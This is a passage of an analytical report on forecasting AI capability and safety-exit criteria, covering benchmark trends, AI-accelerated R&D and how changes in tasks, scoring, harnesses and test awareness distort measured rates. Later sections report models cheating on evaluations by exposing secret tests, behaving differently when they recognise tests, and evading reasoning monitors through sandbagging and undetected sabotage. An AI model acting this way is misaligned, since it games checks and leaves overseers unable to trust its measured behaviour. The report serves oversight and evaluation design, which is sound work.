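ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare developers on equal terms, and more on a second harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities.

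Part of the jump comes from the percentage scale. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, and Strands Agents, an agent software project, gives 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In log-odds, the four scores lie roughly on a straight line, at −5.3, −2.5, −0.8 and 0.5. A forecaster who had only the March and June scores would have predicted about 40% for 3 September using log-odds, and 13% using raw percentages. Both forecasts are too low, but the log-odds forecast would at least have shown that a large rise was coming. In March, no forecast was possible because there was only one score, and it was near zero.

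The games may explain why scores rose so fast. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. A model that works out a game can therefore go from almost no credit to almost full credit on it, and if many games require similar understanding, a single model can make that jump on most of them at once.

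Researchers had an earlier dispute over whether jumps like this are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If an answer has ten parts and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each part right with probability *p* scores *p*¹⁰:

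- 0.1% when *p* is 50%;
- 3% when *p* is 70%;
- 35% when *p* is 90%.

A model's score on a test that gives no partial credit can stay near zero and then shoot up, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of these jumps turned into smooth curves.

Later work partly supported both sides. In 2024 Du and colleagues plotted scores against how well each model predicted text. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, even with smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task, which made the jump appear earlier. From this they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. Analysts can therefore get warning of some jumps, but only by running additional experiments.

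A company with an exit criterion can also track a measure that changes more gradually than the one in the criterion. AISI reports both how often a model finishes a simulated 32-step attack and the average number of steps it completes, so readers can see a model getting closer while its completion rate is still zero. The invented company could likewise count the tasks in which monitors stopped an agent from exceeding its permissions.

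Capability can jump without the release of a new model. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. The invented company restarts its count of good months for each new model, and it should do the same for each new version.

### AI that speeds up its own development

When developers use AI in their research, better models can lead to faster progress, which leads to better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this loop would have to be to sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

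return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given capability requires) divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They estimated the third quantity at 6.5, because the Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes research more than about 15% more productive, since the second quantity must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

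Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The best comparable models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If so, the true average is even further below the threshold.

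But 9% is an average for the whole period, and they expect the effect of each additional point to be rising. In a July note on the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The paper also gives reasons an acceleration might not last. Experiments need computing power that AI researchers can't supply by working faster, and AI may use up the easy improvements first.

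METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence, based on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

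AI progress can double in pace without the self-improvement loop sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Progress can be fast with the number below 1 if something else is driving it, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

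Staff reports suggest that the gap to the threshold may have narrowed. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a real doubling of research productivity would meet the condition if the two models were less than about 4.5 index points apart. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews. Also, people who do their own tasks 12 times as fast don't produce 12 times as much research, because much of the work is waiting for experiments.

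Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They also see the trend late. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration hard to dispute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time.

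Feedback matters most for distant thresholds. The previous section estimated that the best time horizon would pass two months around August 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the horizon would pass that threshold about two months earlier. But ten doublings would take 16 months instead of 36, and the horizon would mathematically become infinite after 18. Some shortage would presumably slow growth before then, but nobody can predict from the curve when that would happen.

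Whether feedback brings an exit closer depends on what the AI is used for. Suppose each quarter the share of tasks in which the hypothetical company's agents would misbehave if unchecked grows by 25%, while improvements to the monitors cut the fraction of misbehavior the monitors miss by 60%. The measured rate then halves each quarter, because 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5.

- If AI doubles the pace of capability growth, so that the first figure becomes 56%, the rate takes 4.9 quarters to fall tenfold instead of 3.3.
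- If AI also doubles the pace of improvement in the monitors, it takes 1.7 quarters.

The second case is possible, since AI tends to improve fastest where a computer can check the result, and a computer can score a monitor on planted violations. Finding violations that nobody thought to plant is much harder to automate.

### How expert forecasts have done

Experts can allow for breaks and feedback that a fitted line would miss, but in recent years they have mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, which implied that progress would almost stop. The best measured value was already 3 hours 6 minutes in May, and Naam's April figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that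 pace, the horizon would pass 3.4 hours within about two and a half weeks of the May measurement and reach about 11 hours by the end of the year.

thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up development by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That range lies below METR's interval for the growth in benchmark scores, though part of that growth may have other causes.

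In a forecast from August 2025 that is still open, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave it 8%.

These misses concern capability, and people remember a surprising miss better than an accurate forecast. Even so, a planner could reasonably set an entry date earlier than the expert median. An exit date usually depends on how fast protections improve, and there is no comparable record of forecasts for that. The closest evidence in this report would be companies' own predictions, which they have rarely published in a form that anyone could score.

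### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England tried to tie a temporary policy to one measured number. It said it wouldn't consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%. It could abandon the promise sooner if expected inflation rose too far, if people lost confidence that inflation would stay low, or if low rates threatened financial stability. The Bank also said that it would reconsider the rate when unemployment reached 7%, but wouldn't automatically raise it.

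In its August 2013 *Inflation Report*, the Bank of England forecast that unemployment would not fall to 7% until the second half of 2016, about three years later. The official rate had already fallen to 6.9% in the three months to February 2014, about six months after the forecast.

The Bank had assumed that as the economy recovered, firms would first get more work out of their existing staff, so unemployment would fall slowly. Instead, productivity stayed weak and firms hired more people. The Bank was wrong about how growth would affect jobs, so a longer series of unemployment figures wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

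By February 2014, with the threshold about to be met, the Bank had replaced it with guidance based on spare capacity, meaning how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. It judged that spare capacity was still 1% to 1.5% of national income, partly because many part-time workers wanted more hours. It also began publishing forecasts for a wider set of indicators. The interest rate didn't rise above 0.5% until August 2018.

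The policy arguably worked as written, since meeting the threshold only opened a review, and the review found that raising rates would be premature. But households and firms had heard a number and a date, and within six months neither applied. An AI company could face the same problem if its agents' breach rate reached 0.1% early because staff had started giving them easier tasks. It would then have met its criterion without the improvement the criterion was meant to show. The company should therefore publish its assumptions about the work, such as the average length of a task, alongside the date, so that others can see when an assumption has failed.

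### Checking a forecast before using it

Analysts can test a forecasting method by applying it to the early part of a data series and comparing its forecasts with later results. They have little reason to trust a method that would have missed badly in the past. Epoch AI ran this test on its four series. Starting with as few as four or five data points, it fitted a curve and measured how far the curve missed the results of the next six months. It then added one data point at a time and repeated the process to the end of the series.

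This check has two weaknesses. The analyst may use knowledge that wasn't available at the time. Epoch's best curve, for example, treated reasoning models separately, which nobody would have known to do in June 2024. The hidden data also may not test the part of the curve that matters. If the invented company fits its first three quarters and predicts the fourth, steady halving gives 1.0% and passes, but so does the curve with a floor.

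Comparing several curves shows how much a forecast depends on which curve is chosen. Epoch compared eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date, and checked whether leaving out individual results changed their ranking. On the three series that had sped up, several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well, so Epoch did not give a precise growth rate. For the invented company, one curve predicts ten months and the other predicts never. The company should publish both results, because averaging them would produce a date that neither curve predicts.

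Refitting the trend over different periods shows whether its pace has been stable. Lyptus' and METR's doubling times both depend heavily on the starting year, so a forecast based on either should give the whole range of dates that different starting years produce. Agreement between periods is weaker evidence, as AISI's stable estimate for February showed.

None of these checks can detect a break that hasn't happened yet, so a forecast also needs a rule for when to abandon it. Suppose the invented company plans a test of 10,000 tasks two quarters from now, about four months before the failure rate is forecast to reach 0.1%. Steady halving predicts 25 failures, and the curve with a floor predicts 43. The company could announce today that it will withdraw the forecast date if the test finds more than 35. The test would exceed that limit about 2% of the time if the halving continues, and about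 87% of the time if the floor is real.

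## When the measurement changes

The invented company found unauthorised actions in 8% of its agents' tasks in one quarter and in 1% three quarters later. The figure could have fallen that far without any change in how the agents behave in real work. Four changes in a measurement can look like progress:

- new test items, such as easier tasks or the removal of faulty ones;
- new scoring rules, which alter what counts as a success or a failure;
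- a new harness, which gives the model different tools, memory or instructions;
- a new response to being tested, such as better behaviour when the model recognises a test.

Each of these changes can also hide real progress. Evaluators choose the items, the scoring and the harness, so they can report changes to them. A change in how a model responds to a test is the hardest to detect because nobody announces it.

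### New test items

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the task suite it uses to measure time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 to 228. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

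Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The forecast of a two-month horizon described earlier needed 4.8 more doublings, so the shorter doubling time alone would bring the forecast date forward by about 97 days. A small part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

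The longest tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can decide a result. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few public optimisation tasks, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had never completed but Opus 4.6 completed every time. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter, rather than that the model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is good at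 optimisation generally.

The kind of task matters as well as its length. METR's November update included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model would have a shorter measured horizon on a suite with many such tasks than on a suite of coding problems.

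Some benchmark items are faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. Of the 138 problems it examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, but it means that at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model that solved everything correctly could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points, and its developer might mistake this for a plateau in ability. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

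In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. That figure covers the whole benchmark, not only Tier 4, the hardest group. Correcting an error in the answer key can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed, so a single trend line should not combine scores from before and after the correction.

Removing faulty items from a safety test can be a mistake. An evaluator might reasonably decide that tasks with contradictory permissions, like those in the previous section, are unfair and delete them. The measured rate would then fall, but if the invented company's staff keep writing such permissions, the agents will keep breaching them in real work.

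Even in a random sample of real work, the mix of tasks can change from month to month. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users. If staff gave agents equal numbers of each, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the work, the average would rise to 63% even if the agents had not improved. An evaluator can keep the mix from affecting the average by reporting a rate for each type of task and combining the rates with fixed weights.

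### New scoring rules

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it turned scores into horizons. Its software had made each model's curve of success against task length slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so the mistake had inflated recent models' horizons more than older ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Even with the corrected method, a more reliable model can have a shorter 50% horizon, which matters to anyone using that horizon as a threshold. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened its curve, and removing them made the curve steeper.

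The scoring of cheating makes a much larger difference. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

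- 11.3 hours if each attempt to cheat counts as a failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval from 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if the evaluator discards those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours);
- over 270 hours if they count as successes.

Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for the wrong skill. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, which makes 270 hours the least plausible figure.

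The waiting-time formula given earlier converts these differences into dates. The table uses METR's unrounded doubling time since 2024, 88.6 days, and assumes that the forecast starts from the named model's horizon.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of March 2026 | Cut of up to 20% | Up to 29 days later |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes | 65 days later |
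| New suite and harness (GPT-5) | 138 to 214 minutes | 56 days earlier |
| Discarding cheating instead of counting it as failure (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.3 to 71 hours | 235 days earlier |
| Counting cheating as success instead of failure (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.3 to over 270 hours | At least 406 days earlier |

A line fitted to many models would move less, unless the change affected all of them. But the rate of cheating may vary between models. If newer models cheat more, METR's usual rule will make progress in ability look slower than it is, and a safeguard that depends on a capability threshold could start too late.

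The right rule depends on the purpose. A government deciding when to impose a safeguard should look at the higher estimates too, because a model that can break into the scoring system has a dangerous skill. In a test of whether agents stay within their permissions, an attempt to cheat should always count as a failure.

### A new harness

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one built around OpenAI's interface. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes don't specifically target the benchmark.

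Both scores are genuine, but only the lower one can be compared with the earlier scores in the previous section. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% beside Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and its footnote about the harness mentions only Astra. Read as a trend, the table shows a rise of about 70 points from Opus 5 to Astra, but the rise on the standard harness was about 32 points.

The higher score can be more useful for safety decisions. If customers will run a model on the stronger harness, a test on the weaker one understates what the model can do for them. An evaluator can use the standard harness to track the trend and the strongest available harness to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

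Smaller changes to the test set-up can matter too. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it made false claims in an internal test, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% about three hours later and 4.2% again by the next evening. If lifting a safeguard had required a rate below 3%, Astra would have met that threshold on the evening of 3 September and missed it a day later.

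Other figures also changed. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of recent hacking exercises rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI told Fortune that the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers couldn't buy. The launch post now gives 5.5% again.

OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the model people can use. This is plausible, particularly since some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can also rerun evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. They pointed out that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of items in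 the hallucination test. An exit criterion should therefore require the evaluator to record the settings before the run and to publish every run and the reason for any correction.

METR gives a better example of how to change a harness. It moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect at the same time as it changed its tasks. To separate the two effects, it ran the old tasks on both harnesses with five models. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, but the differences across the five models went in both directions. With the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons on both harnesses. METR could therefore attribute most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

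### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, so they miss any awareness the model doesn't write down. In June 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation itself. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated.

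Suppose, as the worst case, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises,

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − *a*).

A rise in *a* from 2% to 20.6% would lower the measured rate by about 19%. For the invented company, whose rate halves every quarter, that equals about four weeks of progress. Awareness at this level wouldn't by itself invalidate a large improvement.

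Rising awareness of the tests could produce the whole trend. If the company's agents had a true failure rate of 8% throughout, but recognised 0%, 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the tests in four successive quarters, the evaluator would measure 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. The forecast would still put the measured rate at 0.1% ten months after the last test. By then the agents would recognise nearly 99% of the tests, but they would still take unauthorised actions in 8% of real tasks after the company stopped requiring human approval.

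While the approval rule is in force, the company can check for this by having approvers record how often they refuse an action because it lies outside the agent's permissions. If they still refuse an action for this reason in 8% of tasks while the test shows 1%, the test is not measuring real behaviour. This check can fail too, because an agent may propose different actions when it knows a person will review them.

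Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be more willing to attack them because it expects no real harm, and the test would then overstate the danger. An evaluator who finds that test awareness has risen therefore knows that the result is less reliable, but can't correct it without knowing how the model behaves both when it recognises a test and when it doesn't.

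A test built from real work, such as OpenAI's simulation of coding work described earlier, should be harder for the model to recognise as a test than a scenario invented to tempt it. The simulated tools may still reveal the test, for instance if a program responds too quickly or a file that should exist is missing.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors can also miss more of what a model does. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is easier to trust in most respects but harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

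When a monitor catches a smaller share of misbehaviour, the measured rate falls just as it would if behaviour had improved. If agents misbehave in 0.2% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of cases, the measured rate is 0.18%. If the next model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 45% of cases, the measured rate falls to 0.09%, and the company meets its threshold.

This matters because Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding simulation. Lower monitorability could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as its predecessor's. OpenAI's evidence doesn't suggest a drop that large in ordinary work, since it comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. Anyone with the logs can also see many unauthorised actions without reading the model's reasoning. Astra's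 attacks on decoy targets fell to zero, and a model can't hide such an attack just by leaving it out of its reasoning. Astra could still have avoided the decoys because it recognised the test, so evaluators need evidence against both test recognition and lower monitorability.

METR anticipated this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model obviously cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because OpenAI would then probably detect worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether they have, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

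A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model can do without writing it out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured this ability by having Astra answer without first writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The forum post estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, though the true figure could be from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and had estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A plan for a short unauthorised action might therefore never appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI says Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

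The evaluator should use planted violations to measure the monitor's catch rate again for every new model, then divide the measured failure rate by that rate. In the example above, 0.09% divided by 45% gives 0.2%, the true rate. The correction works only if the monitor catches real violations as well as planted ones, which is less likely if the model hides its intentions.

### Linking an old measure to a new one

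Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau's regular survey asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to 18%. The increase came from the broader question rather than from a near doubling of AI use within weeks. Some of the newly counted firms had presumably been using AI for years in marketing or accounting.

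Without an overlap, nobody can say how much of the rise of eight percentage points came from the wording rather than real growth. If the bureau had asked a random half of the firms the old question and the other half the new one for one round, the difference in their answers would have estimated the effect of the wording. Analysts can safely use the new series alone, which rose to 22% over the following eight months.

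METR did have an overlap between the old and new versions when it changed its tasks, so the two can be linked. The table shows the 50% time horizons, in minutes, of five models released in 2025.

| Model | Old version | New version | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

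The geometric mean of the five ratios is 1.23. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the old version and no published result on the new one at the time. Multiplying by 1.23 gives an estimate of about 210 minutes, but the individual ratios would give estimates from 185 to 268 minutes.

This factor would be badly wrong for older models. It would convert the 8.5 minutes of one GPT-4 version to more than 10, when METR measured 3.6. A better link for the whole series fits a straight line to the logarithms of all seven models that METR's release lists with horizons on both versions, including two versions of GPT-4:

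ln(new) = −1.06 + 1.26 × ln(old).

The slope means that one doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one. The old doubling time for models since 2023, 165 days, becomes 165 ÷ 1.26 = 131 days, which matches METR's direct fit to the new data. Both calculations rely on largely the same models, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. It does show that a constant factor leaves the doubling time unchanged and so would have missed the most important effect of the revision.

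A link is reliable only for models similar to those tested on both versions. The strongest model in the overlap had a horizon of about five hours, so using the line to convert a horizon of 40 hours would be guesswork. A link also becomes harder to make the longer an evaluator waits. METR couldn't retest some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

Results are easier to compare across a change in scoring than across a change in tasks or harness, because an evaluator who kept the records can rescore the old runs. In November OpenAI reissued its figures on agents' success at research tasks, using what Naam describes as an updated methodology. The new figures go back to March, so readers can follow the trend from then without combining them with the series OpenAI published in September.

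### Protecting the exit criterion

The simplest protection is to freeze one version of the test for as long as the safeguard lasts. The invented company would then use the same tasks, scoring rules and harness every month, so its results would be comparable. But a frozen test goes out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that strong models had nearly exhausted the test suite it released at the end of January. A frozen set of jailbreaks would likewise provide little evidence about attacks developed since. Freezing the test also gives the company more time to train its agents on similar tasks.

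Hidden test tasks reduce that last problem. The evaluator can keep most tasks secret and compare results on them with results on the published ones. A large gap is a reason to investigate, though the case of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that it doesn't prove the model had seen the published tasks. Secrecy makes faulty tasks harder to find, because outsiders can't examine them. A model can also recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the task.

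An independent evaluator has less reason to choose the settings that give the best score, but its independence can be limited. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Outside evaluators may also lack the time to test every model. They can make mistakes too, as METR's correction in March showed, though METR publishes its data and analysis code, which makes mistakes easier for others to find.

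The company also needs a rule, written before the first test, for what happens to the threshold when the test changes. One version would have four parts:

1. Only the outside evaluator may change the test, and must publish the reason before seeing any results on the new version.
2. For three months, the evaluator runs the old and new versions side by side, on at least five different agents.
3. During those months, an agent must pass both versions before the company may drop human approval.
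4. If the two versions rank the agents very differently, the evaluator explains why before anyone uses the new one, and the count of good months restarts.

Requiring two passes makes the criterion harder to meet by chance. An agent with an 82% chance of passing each version has a 67% chance of passing both, if the results are independent. A company in a hurry might therefore resist a better test, and a company that wants to keep the approval rule could ask for constant revisions. Limiting planned revisions to one a year, with an exception for serious faults, would discourage both.

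The rule must also specify whether the threshold changes. Suppose the same agents take unauthorised actions in 0.2% of the old tasks and 0.3% of the new ones. Raising the threshold from 0.1% to 0.15% would keep the criterion equally difficult to meet, and would be right if the evaluator had deliberately made the new tasks riskier than real work. If the new tasks instead resemble real work more closely, the old test understated the risk. The threshold should then stay at 0.1%, because the company chose it as the rate of unauthorised actions it could tolerate, and the forecast date should move later.
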